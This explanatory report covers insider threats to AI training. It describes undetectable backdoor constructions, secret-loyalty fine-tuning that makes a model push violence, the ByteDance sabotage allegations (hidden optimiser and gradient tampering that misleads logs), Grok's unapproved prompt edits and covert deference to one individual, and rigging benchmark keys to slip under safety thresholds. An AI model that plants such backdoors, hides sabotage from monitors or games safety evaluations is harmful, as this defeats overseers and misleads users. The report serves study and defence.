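A coin toss has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. A backdoor is undetectable if every feasible test has an advantage close to 0. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests limited to submitting inputs and observing outputs, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests with access to the weights and training data.

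The black-box result covers every type of model. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on them. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the component determines the output. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. But someone who reads the weights may well find the component, because the basic construction does not hide it.

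The white-box result covers much simpler models. The main one, random Fourier features, classifies an input *x* by the sign of a weighted sum of cosines:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ_*i* *w*_*i* cos(2π(*g*_*i*·*x* + *b*_*i*)) )

An honest trainer draws the vectors *g*_*i* and the numbers *b*_*i* at random, then trains only the weights *w*_*i*. A dishonest trainer picks a secret key *k* and draws the *g*_*i* so that each product *g*_*i*·*k* is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to any input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign, so the sum changes sign and the decision flips.

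No feasible test can distinguish the doctored vectors from random ones, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result, under a different assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a standard building block.

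In both cases the attacker uses the right data and the right algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. A client could therefore have proof that the agreed code ran on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

The theorem covers models that keep their random layer fixed, whereas modern networks train all their layers. The cosine backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the key gives its holder no real advantage, because an attacker without it can efficiently find changes that work even better.

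The attack needs no special tools. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with two free numerical libraries, and their statistical tests could not distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones. Results from a few tests are much weaker evidence of undetectability than a proof covering all feasible tests, and the researchers did not try to reproduce that proof.

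### Extending the theorem to modern networks

In 2026, three groups tried to bring the result closer to the networks people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hid small changes under random noise in the last layers of trained image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on more than 93 per cent of triggered images and lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 points.

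Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has similar noise added. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training does not produce such a model. The proof therefore leaves open whether a test could tell the backdoored model from the original. Eggen and colleagues planted their own backdoor in two modern types of image network, but only conjecture that it is undetectable.

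Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for a restricted class of deep networks. The first layer must be random, stay fixed during training and compress *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m*. The later layers must never turn a small difference into a very large one, or the reverse. Even a test with unlimited computing power then has an advantage of at most roughly √(*m*/*n*). Here the key instead lets its holder change an input substantially while barely changing the output, which could help someone slip an altered image past a system meant to detect the change.

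The theory is less advanced for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues write that Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to some language models in 2024, but that the cryptographic technique involved is still far too inefficient for practical use.

These constructions all require control over the weights or the randomness. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned labels alone cannot achieve the same protection. If a model can learn to recognise a trigger from a given number of labelled examples, a defender with that many examples can run the same training and obtain a detector. If the trigger's rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

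The result assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part in practice. Under that assumption, the defender can in principle recover an annotator's backdoor from enough examples, but an engineer who controls the randomness may be able to plant one that can't be recovered that way.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. One method, proposed in the 2022 paper, is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This stops triggers much smaller than the noise from working, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

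*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses an older idea from computer science. Suppose a program that adds numbers is wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks it to add the results, 27 and 23. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

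The method helps against backdoors because the user asks the model only random questions, never the one the attacker prepared, and works out the answer to that one from the model's replies. It needs no access to the weights and does not assume that the model is trustworthy. But the true answers must have a known mathematical structure. The proofs cover answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, and some simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has a formula of this kind for whether a post is negative, so the method does not yet protect the models that most companies use.

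### Hidden loyalty to a person or group

The insiders with the most control over training may also have the most to gain from misusing it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the head of an AI company could make its models secretly loyal and use them to seize power. A conventional coup needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems did more of the work of armies and governments, secretly loyal systems could replace much of that cooperation.

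*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that senior executives and technical leads are especially well placed to do this. They can override security controls, they have direct access to the training systems and to versions of the models that do not refuse harmful requests, and they will be among the last staff whom AI replaces. According to the essay, several states are likely to have covert insiders at the leading companies.

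The main experimental evidence comes from Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open language model, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. The training set of about 60,000 conversations also included some in which the model refused users who did not hold such views or who supported someone else.

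The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations meant to activate it, in at most 2.5 per cent of those where the user lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1 per cent of those about another politician. Auditors who could only talk to the models never uncovered the loyalty unless they knew which politician to ask about, even when they knew what kind of user would activate it. When they knew the politician, direct questions exposed it in 10 to 17 per cent of attempts, with each rate based on only 30 replies.

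Lamerton and Roger planted the loyalty through data, and a second AI model that read samples of the training set could identify the poisoned conversations, though less precisely when they were rarer. An insider might avoid this detection by generating the conversations inside the training code, as in the blind backdoor attack. Lamerton and Roger did not test this approach, which would be harder than inserting a name into a review because the code would have to produce thousands of convincing conversations.

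*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a less clear case, in which a leading deployed model regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* identifies the developer as xAI, which called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows that a model can defer to one person without telling its users, but it is not evidence that an insider arranged this.

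One objection is that such an attack may not yet be worthwhile. *Secretly loyal AIs*, an essay from October 2025, argued that a secret loyalty in Claude Opus 4, then a recent model, would gain an attacker nothing because the model was not intelligent enough to use it. This objection becomes weaker as models become more capable.

The experiment also did not reproduce the scenario that Davidson and colleagues fear. Lamerton and Roger's models encouraged certain users to act, but did not make plans or pursue the politician's interests on their own. Even this limited loyalty was much harder to plant than a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which the same method installed almost perfectly with fewer than 1,000 examples.

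Researchers already study models that might acquire hidden goals by accident. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* argues that a secret loyalty differs because it has a beneficiary, which gives auditors something to look for. They could test a model against a list of people in a position to benefit. Lamerton and Roger tried a version of this on their middle-sized model, using auditors who knew exactly what behaviour to look for. The loyalty showed in 18 per cent of replies about the actual beneficiary, a politician, and in 4 to 8 per cent of those about four other politicians. In a related test, however, the smallest model gave apparently loyal answers in 70 per cent of conversations before any loyalty training.

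## Which insiders are known to have sabotaged AI training?

Only one case of an insider sabotaging model training has become public in any detail. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed the intern Tian Keyu for interfering with his colleagues' training runs. Tian admits stopping some of them. His former colleagues also accuse him of months of code poisoning, but no court has ruled on the accusation. In a separate case, a Beijing court imprisoned an engineer who deleted another department's models and training data. An episode at the AI company xAI and a campaign called Poison Fountain resemble these cases, but nobody used inside access to tamper with training in either one.

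### The dismissal and the lawsuit

Tian, a graduate student at Peking University, had interned on ByteDance's commercial technology team since 2021. ByteDance did not announce his dismissal. The story came out on 18 October 2024 through messages in several WeChat groups, according to *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. People in the groups claimed that malicious code had spread to more than 8,000 chips and might have cost tens of millions of dollars.

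The next day, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with the training of a research project, but called the rumoured damage "seriously exaggerated" and denied any effect on its products or its main AI models. Fortune's report of the denial, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024), still put the damage at $10 million in its headline, a figure that came from social-media posts. The news site Futurism noted that outsiders could hardly tell whether ByteDance was playing the damage down.

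In an internal notice that November, ByteDance said the intern had acted because he was unhappy with how his team shared out its resources, according to the South China Morning Post. The company had at first left any discipline to his university, but TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, reports that it sued after he repeatedly denied involvement. ByteDance asked the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Reuters called it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, particularly for so much.

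The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, one-sixteenth of the damages claimed. It treated Tian's conduct as a breach of contract and rejected the demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which had seen a ruling, reported that he also forfeited all his pay, according to Phoenix Tech's *Intern Dismissed by ByteDance Raises Nearly $30 Million* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' pay plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited pay is part of that sum or in addition to it. The full judgment is not public. ByteDance appealed, and the higher court had not ruled by mid-October 2026.

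The award is weak evidence of what Tian did, because even an intern who only shut down a colleague's program would probably have broken his contract.

### Two accounts from October 2026

Tian gave his first full account on 12 October 2026, on the Chinese podcast *Elsewhere*. A few days earlier, news broke that investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company, valuing it at about $200 million. Huxiu's *Tian Keyu Swears That a Lie Would Ruin His Research for Life* (2026) reports that former colleagues published a statement of more than 10,000 Chinese characters less than 13 hours after the interview appeared. They urged investors to check his record.

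In Tian's version, a new intern, whom he calls A, began using other people's computing time and then shut down their programs. A picked on people too timid to object, and the team's manager did nothing about their complaints. Tian had GPT write a program that stopped or froze A's jobs to free the GPUs (the chips that train models) for everyone else. He says he ran it by hand about five times in about ten days and never interfered with anyone else's experiments. He accepts that this was wrong and describes it as fighting fire with fire.

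Yang (2026) reports in *Former ByteDance Intern Tian Keyu Responds to "Model Poisoning"* that Tian rejects the word "poisoning". If he did only what he admits, he is right, because stopping a job wastes time and money but does not change what a model learns. But the actions his former colleagues describe would be code poisoning.

They say Tian sabotaged two projects between March and the end of July 2024. He allegedly began with LlamaGen, a small image-generation project led by another intern, and later moved on to Goku, a large video-generation project. ByteDance launched Goku in April and began giving it extra GPUs in June. At the time, Tian was running a project that competed for those GPUs and used an image-generation method called VAR to make pictures from written descriptions.

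The table compares the two accounts with ByteDance's notice from 2024.

| | Tian (2026) | Former colleagues (2026) | ByteDance (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About five times in about ten days | Nearly five months, from March to July | June to July |
| Target | One intern's jobs | LlamaGen, then Goku | A team research project |
| Method | A program that stopped or froze jobs | Hidden changes to model files and shared training software | Writing and altering code |
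| Motive | To stop an intern who was bullying others | Linked to his project's shortage of GPUs | Unhappiness with the sharing of resources |

Both accounts have changed since 2024. In October 2024, a screenshot attributed to Tian circulated on WeChat. In it he said that he had left ByteDance after finishing a paper, and that someone else had then altered the code and blamed him. On the podcast he said he had never denied his actions or accused anyone else. ByteDance insiders also said in 2024 that he had gone to the police to complain about false rumours. Tian now says he went, with the company's knowledge, to find out who was writing posts about the affair.

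The alleged duration of the attacks has also grown. ChinaTalk quotes a web page from October 2024 on which people describing themselves as Tian's former colleagues accused him of attacking the code for two months. The 2026 statement gives the duration as nearly five months. Z Finance's *The Two Faces of Tian Keyu* (2026) reports that the team connected LlamaGen's problems with Tian only later, when it reviewed old code changes, which may partly explain the increase.

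### The alleged tampering

LlamaGen learned to make pictures from captions. It used an existing language model, T5, to turn each caption into a list of numbers, called features, that represent its meaning. According to the former colleagues, Tian added random noise to T5's weights and then rescaled them to their original overall size. Z Finance instead reports that the noise went into features the team had computed in advance and stored on a shared disk. Either way, the image model would have learned from features that misrepresented the captions.

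Rescaling matters because automatic checks often look only at the size of such lists. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are the same size:

√(3² + 4²) = √((−4)² + 3²) = 5

But they point in different directions, and the direction carries much of the meaning. A program that monitors only size would miss this. Nobody suspected sabotage at the time. Z Finance reports that LlamaGen's lead developer spent weeks adjusting settings and checking the storage system before a fresh download of T5 solved the problem.

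For Goku, the former colleagues say, Tian altered the copies of PyTorch, a widely used training library, on the team's shared machines. They describe changes to several parts of the training step:

- The optimiser, the code that updates the weights, sometimes moved them in the direction that increased the loss.
- Engineers normally cap the size of the gradient so that one odd batch cannot throw the model off course. The altered code doubled the gradient instead, while the logs still showed normal values.
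- The machines must all shuffle the data into the same order so that each can take a different share. They do this by starting from the same number, called a seed. The altered code took the seed from the clock, so the orders no longer matched. Some examples could then come up repeatedly and others never.
- After each step, the machines combine their results. Very occasionally, one process would skip this stage and leave all the others waiting until the job failed.

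The former colleagues also say that he restored the original modification dates on the files he had changed, and left himself a way to send commands to the machines through a shared disk. Z Finance also describes a script that replaced invalid numbers with zeros, so that a ruined model would keep training for days before anyone noticed.

All of these changes would make training fail or produce a worse model. Nobody has accused Tian of planting a backdoor in a model.

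### Why the team suspected its hardware

Large training runs often fail without sabotage. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, according to Huxiu. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 800 would fail about once every two and a half days.

Z Finance describes Goku's cluster as about a hundred machines with several hundred GPUs. At first, training broke down every one to three days, depending on the report, which would not have seemed strange for a cluster of that size. Later it could barely run for two or three hours. That failure rate is about 25 times what Llama 3's record would suggest for 800 GPUs, but by then the team had spent weeks looking for ordinary faults.

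The failures also looked like hardware faults. One machine in a hundred would produce absurd numbers, then work perfectly when engineers tested it alone. A process that failed to join the others looked much like a bad network connection. Nobody could repeat a failed run because of the random seeds. Because the logged gradient values looked normal, engineers had less reason to suspect the training code.

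For the worst month or two, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the training around the clock and met every morning and evening. The former colleagues say Tian came to some of the meetings and was in the group chat where they discussed the faults. He allegedly used what he learned there to change his code before they could find it. Rogelberg cites posts from October 2024 that already accused the intern of attending meetings while "pretending to be clueless". According to Huxiu, the repeated failures made many on the team doubt their own technical judgement.

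On 30 July 2024, a team member investigating the faults found that someone had altered the PyTorch file that shuffles the data on one machine. Login records showed only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Tian told his manager that he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. The next day, another colleague found scripts in Tian's personal directory that seemed to match the faults of the previous months. ByteDance's security staff then questioned him, and the company dismissed him in August.

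The login records show who could have altered the file, but not who did. The scripts, if genuine, are much stronger evidence. But outsiders have seen only the extracts that the former colleagues chose to publish, and cannot check them against ByteDance's systems.

### The substituted demonstration

The former colleagues also accuse Tian of faking his own project's results. In 2024 he ran a demonstration on the team's internal Discord server, where colleagues could type a description and get a picture. They thought they were testing the VAR model that he was training on about a thousand GPUs. They say they discovered after his dismissal that the pictures came from PixArt, an open-source model.

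The demonstration program allegedly added the word "City" to the start of every description. The former colleagues believe this was meant to stop anyone from giving PixArt the same description and noticing how similar the pictures were. It would also explain why testers kept seeing buildings in the background. Tian had packaged the program so that the engineers who installed it could not read it. The former colleagues say that when the team examined the real model, it was far worse than the demonstration had suggested. The team had to start again, and the new work became a model called Infinity.

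If the accusation is true, Tian misled the people who allocated GPUs, and a failing project kept about a thousand of them. That misconduct would differ from sabotaging Goku because it misled colleagues about a model without changing the model. A colleague could have uncovered it by loading the saved VAR weights and generating pictures independently.

The demonstration involved an internal text-to-image version of VAR. The original VAR paper, which won a best-paper award at the AI conference NeurIPS in December 2024, reported results on a standard image benchmark, and its code is public. According to Zimubang's *Doubts over Tian Keyu's "Poisoning"* (2026), the former colleagues also accuse Tian of faking results in the prize-winning work. The substituted demonstration would not be enough to prove that accusation.

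### How much of this is established?

Nobody disputes that Tian used code to interfere with a colleague's training jobs without permission, or that ByteDance dismissed him for it. He says he apologised at a large internal meeting in late July 2024, and he accepts the 500,000 yuan award as fair.

ByteDance's notice contradicts Tian's account of how long the interference lasted and why he did it, and supports his former colleagues' claim that the interference went on in June and July. But only the former colleagues allege that he sabotaged LlamaGen from March or substituted the demonstration. All three have a stake in the dispute. The former colleagues have a grievance because they lost months of work, Tian has investors to reassure, and ByteDance has a lawsuit to win.

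The former colleagues put their names to the accusations. Huxiu counts five witnesses, among them the first author of LlamaGen and two joint first authors of Goku. Phoenix Tech checked the public profiles of three and confirmed that they had been interns at ByteDance (*Tian Keyu, Intern Fired by ByteDance, Founds Company Valued at $200 Million*, 2026). They were therefore in a position to know what happened and would risk their reputations by inventing it. No court has ruled on their wider allegations, and neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to the statement when Phoenix Tech published its article.

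Motive is harder to judge. Z Finance argues that the alleged tampering does not fit Tian's explanation, because training that runs and fails wastes GPUs instead of freeing them for timid colleagues. It adds that LlamaGen used fewer than a hundred GPUs, too few for anyone to have been monopolising them. But the small number of GPUs also weakens ByteDance's explanation, because if he did sabotage LlamaGen, a dispute over GPUs would be a poor reason to attack a project that used so few.

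### The engineer who deleted another department's files

The case with the clearest legal outcome involved a much cruder act. An engineer surnamed Wang worked in a Beijing company's department for AI-made short dramas. According to IT Home's *Verdict in Beijing's First Criminal Case of "Sabotaging an AI Model"* (2026), the company moved the department's data to a new server cluster and told staff they no longer had permission to use the old one. Everyone in the department, including Wang, acknowledged the message.

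At about 4 p.m. on 3 September 2024, Wang logged in to the old cluster with his existing password. He couldn't find his department's folder, so he opened one belonging to the AI games department and tried to list its contents. When the system was slow to respond, he cancelled the request, entered a command to delete everything in the folder, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer and stopped it.

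The folder held models that generate 3D objects from text, along with their training data. The deletion affected about 89 terabytes, which some summaries wrongly describe as training data alone. It also disabled the company's training system and halted the games department's research projects. The court convicted Wang of damaging a computer information system, sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and ordered him to pay the company just over 204,000 yuan. A higher court dismissed his appeal on 26 June 2026.

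This offence requires intent under Chinese law, so the conviction implies that the court did not regard the deletion as an accident. But intent in Chinese law includes knowing that an act will cause harm and letting it happen, so the verdict does not show that Wang set out to wreck the company's models. IT Home reports no motive and no finding by the court about what he hoped to achieve.

Wang was an insider under CISA's definition, which includes people who once had authorised access. The company had withdrawn his permission but had evidently left his password working. He destroyed material that other people needed for training, and they could see that it was gone. Unlike in the allegations against Tian, he did nothing to change what a model learned.

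### Grok's instructions and Poison Fountain

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed staff in 2025 for unapproved changes to its chatbot Grok. In February, users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added it without asking anyone. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and altered Grok's instructions in the early hours of 14 May. It did not name the person, and the public has only the company's word that the change was unauthorised.

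Both changes involved the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Editing it can change the model's answers immediately, without any training, and the company can undo the damage just as quickly by restoring the old text. Sabotaged training is harder to undo because it changes the model's weights, so the company may have to return to an earlier copy of the model or train it again.

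In January 2026, the technology news site The Register reported on a campaign called Poison Fountain. Its organisers ask website owners to link to pages of subtly faulty code, hoping that AI companies will collect the pages and train on them. An anonymous organiser told The Register that five people were involved and that some of them worked for large American AI companies. The Register could not verify this.

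Even if the organisers work for AI companies, the campaign does not use their access, since any outsider could publish the same web pages. They cite the 250-document result, but that result concerned a simple backdoor. Making models worse at programming in general is closer to the sabotage that Halder and colleagues studied, which requires more poisoned data as the training set grows.

### Why so few cases are known

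Wang's colleagues found out within a day because their files were disappearing. More careful tampering may leave no sign except a model slightly worse than its developers had hoped, and most disappointing models have innocent explanations. LlamaGen's developer fixed his problem without learning what had caused it. If nobody had opened the altered file on 30 July, the Goku team might also have reinstalled its software, seen the faults disappear and blamed unreliable machines.

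A successful backdoor would be even less likely to attract attention. The known cases all caused obvious trouble, so they are a poor guide to how often insiders tamper with models quietly.

Companies also have reasons not to report what they find. Customers may lose confidence in a model if they learn that an employee tampered with it, and publishing the method could help someone else copy it. ByteDance kept Tian's dismissal quiet for two months and commented only after rumours had spread. xAI explained the changes to Grok after users had noticed them. Most of the public technical detail about the ByteDance case comes from a web page that the people affected put online more than two years after the events.

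## What happens when someone alters a benchmark's answer key?

An insider who changes 3 per cent of a benchmark's answers lowers an ordinary model's score by a little under 3 points. A model trained to give the false answers loses no points, so it appears to be about 3 points better than an equally good model. Popular benchmarks contain enough accidental errors to hide changes of this size.

### The effect on scores

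Take a multiple-choice benchmark with *k* options per question and a model whose true accuracy is *a*. An insider picks a share *e* of the questions at random and marks a wrong option as the right answer to each. On the untouched questions the model's accuracy is still *a*. On an altered question, it gets the point only if it makes a mistake and happens to choose the insider's option. If its mistakes fall evenly across the *k* − 1 wrong options, the chance of this is (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1). Its overall score is therefore:

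ordinary score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1)

Now suppose someone has tuned a second model, equally accurate, to give the false answer to every altered question. It gets full marks on those questions:

tuned score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *e*

If the benchmark has 1,000 four-option questions, the insider alters the answers to 30 of them and both models are 90 per cent accurate, the ordinary model scores 87.4 per cent (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.1/3). The tuned model scores 90.3 per cent (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.03).

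Almost all of the 2.9-point gap comes from points the ordinary model loses. The tuned model's score is only 0.3 points above its true accuracy, so a sceptic who tested it on similar questions would get about the same score.

The gap is also too large to dismiss easily as luck. For a model that is 90 per cent accurate on 1,000 questions, the standard error, which measures how much a score varies with the choice of questions, is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 points. If two models' mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1.4 points, so a gap of 2.9 would just pass the usual test of two standard errors. Models tend to miss many of the same questions, which makes this standard error smaller and the false lead more convincing. Running the test again would not remove the false lead, because the false answers would still be in the key.

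An insider who can see the models' answers, such as a leaderboard operator, needs fewer changes and no tuned model. Suppose two models each miss 100 of the 1,000 questions. The operator finds 15 that the favoured model got wrong and its rival got right, and changes the key to match the favoured model's answers. The favoured model's score rises from 90 to 91.5 per cent, and the rival's falls from 90 to 88.5 per cent.

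Real models choose some wrong options more often than others. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight language models all gave the same answer to between 55 and 59 per cent of the questions in three medical benchmarks, and 13 to 22 per cent of those shared answers were wrong. This barely changes the score in the example. The ordinary model would score 87.6 per cent instead of 87.4 if all its mistakes on the altered questions matched the false key, and 87.3 per cent if none did. The choice of questions matters slightly more. The model would score 87.0 per cent if the insider altered only questions that it would have answered correctly.

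### Slipping under a safety threshold

Altering the answer key of a safety test can push a model's score below the level that triggers precautions. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards before releasing any model that scores 80 per cent or more on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and its new model would score 82 per cent with the correct key. If an insider alters 30 of the 1,000 four-option answers at random, the expected score falls to 0.82 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.18/3 = 0.797, or 79.7 per cent, which is too low to require the safeguards. An insider who knows which questions the model answers correctly can bring the score below 80 per cent by altering the answers to 21 of them.

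Nobody has to tune a model for this, because the insider wants a low score and an ordinary model gets one when it is graded against a false key. A fixed threshold also makes a small change more useful to the insider. A loss of 2.3 points might move a model down one place on a leaderboard, but here it determines whether the company adds the safeguards.

### Honest mistakes in well-known benchmarks

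Thirty false answers in 1,000 would not stand out in many benchmarks. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Software flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions. Crowd workers then checked flagged items, five workers to each item, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15 per cent in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 per cent in QuickDraw, a set of doodles.

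About 6 per cent of the labels in ImageNet, for years the standard test for recognising objects in photographs, were wrong. Experts who also checked a sample of photographs that had not been flagged as possible errors put the figure nearer 20 per cent, though most of the additional problems were photographs that fitted more than one label.

MMLU, a collection of academic multiple-choice questions, was long a standard test for language models. One question asks for a biotic (living) factor that could affect a population's growth. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) points out that the answer key lists the destruction of the ozone layer, but the correct answer is a sudden fall in the supply of animals for food.

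Researchers are still finding such errors. Yue and Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. An earlier expert review had missed 29 of the 63 but had found 51 errors that the models did not unanimously dispute. The known total is therefore 114, about 2 per cent of the questions.

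Having experts write a benchmark does not prevent mistakes, and may make them harder to notice. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult maths problems that specialists wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the figure was 42 per cent. The institute corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

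FrontierMath requires exact answers rather than multiple-choice selections, so a model has almost no chance of matching a wrong key by luck. Its score is therefore *a*(1 − *e*), where *a* is the share of problems it solves correctly and *e* is the share of listed answers that are wrong. If all 147 errors had made the listed answer wrong, a perfect solver could have scored at most 58 per cent. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the main set of problems.

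Few people could have noticed the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems. Keeping the rest secret prevents developers from training on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from finding wrong ones. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it, which led to a separate dispute.

### Why honest mistakes give cover

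Random mistakes in a key lower scores but usually leave the ranking alone. Rearranging the formula for an ordinary model shows why:

ordinary score = *a*[1 − *ek*/(*k* − 1)] + *e*/(*k* − 1)

With 3 per cent of a four-option key wrong, this comes to 0.96*a* + 0.01. A more accurate model still always scores higher than a less accurate one, and the gaps between models shrink by only 4 per cent. Models with true accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent would score 87.4 and 77.8 per cent.

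Audit results mostly match the formula. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor flagged 125 medical questions whose keys looked faulty or disputable, and a second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the key, failed to clear them. Removing those questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points and left their order unchanged, except that two tied models were no longer tied. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) likewise reports higher scores and similar rankings after the FrontierMath corrections, even though the original had far more errors.

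It is therefore reasonable to compare models on a benchmark with some mistakes, and there is little reason to pay experts to check every answer. This tolerance helps an insider. If a key already has 33 honest errors in every 1,000 answers, an insider who adds 30 more raises the total to 63, which is about the rate that Northcutt and colleagues found in ImageNet. Anyone who finds one of the false answers will probably take it for another mistake. Rechecking the key can show that an answer is wrong, but it can seldom show whether someone made it wrong on purpose.

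An insider might be able to favour one model while making only genuine corrections to the answer key. Someone who knows how each model answered could fix the mistakes that lower the favoured model's score and leave those that lower its rivals' scores.

Honest mistakes in an answer key can also favour some models. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on only the ImageNet photographs for which reviewers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large network, came first with the original wrong labels and 29th with the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models had learned the labellers' typical mistakes, or that developers had favoured models that repeat those mistakes by choosing designs for years based on ImageNet scores. Either way, NASNet resembled the tuned model in the example above. These photographs were a small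 part of the benchmark, and correcting their labels hardly changed the overall ranking of the 34 models.

### Tests that reject correct programs

The answer key for a programming benchmark is usually a set of automated tests that a model's code must pass. A faulty test is harder to recognise than a wrong letter in a multiple-choice key, because it may correctly test for something the question doesn't require.

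SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of each bug and changes the code, and hidden tests then check whether the change works. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after three software engineers had reviewed each problem. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

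OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems, with at least six engineers examining each, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of one specific solution. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the bug description. A correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features. The tests for one mathematics library covered three bugs, although the description mentioned only one.

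OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 of them were faulty, which is 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 problems. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 in this way.

These faults could favor models that had seen the original fix during training, because those models could supply the name that the tests required. OpenAI noticed this when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software had gained such a setting in about version 4.1. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of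 the problem, for at least some tasks.

The faults in SWE-bench Verified appear to be accidental, but a dishonest benchmark author could create the same advantage on purpose. The author would write tests that depend on a name that the task description doesn't mention, then tell one developer the name. The official solution would still pass the tests, so a routine check of that solution would find nothing wrong.

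### Changing the scoring code

Altering 30 answers takes 30 edits, any of which a reviewer might notice, while one change to the code that runs and scores the test can affect every question. A benchmark author could, for instance, make the code match answers more loosely when they are in a style that one model tends to use, or allow more time on tasks where that model is slow. If another AI model judges the answers, replacing the judge or rewording its instructions can change the ranking. Anyone who reruns the official evaluation will get the same distorted result, so these changes are safer for the insider than publishing a made-up number.

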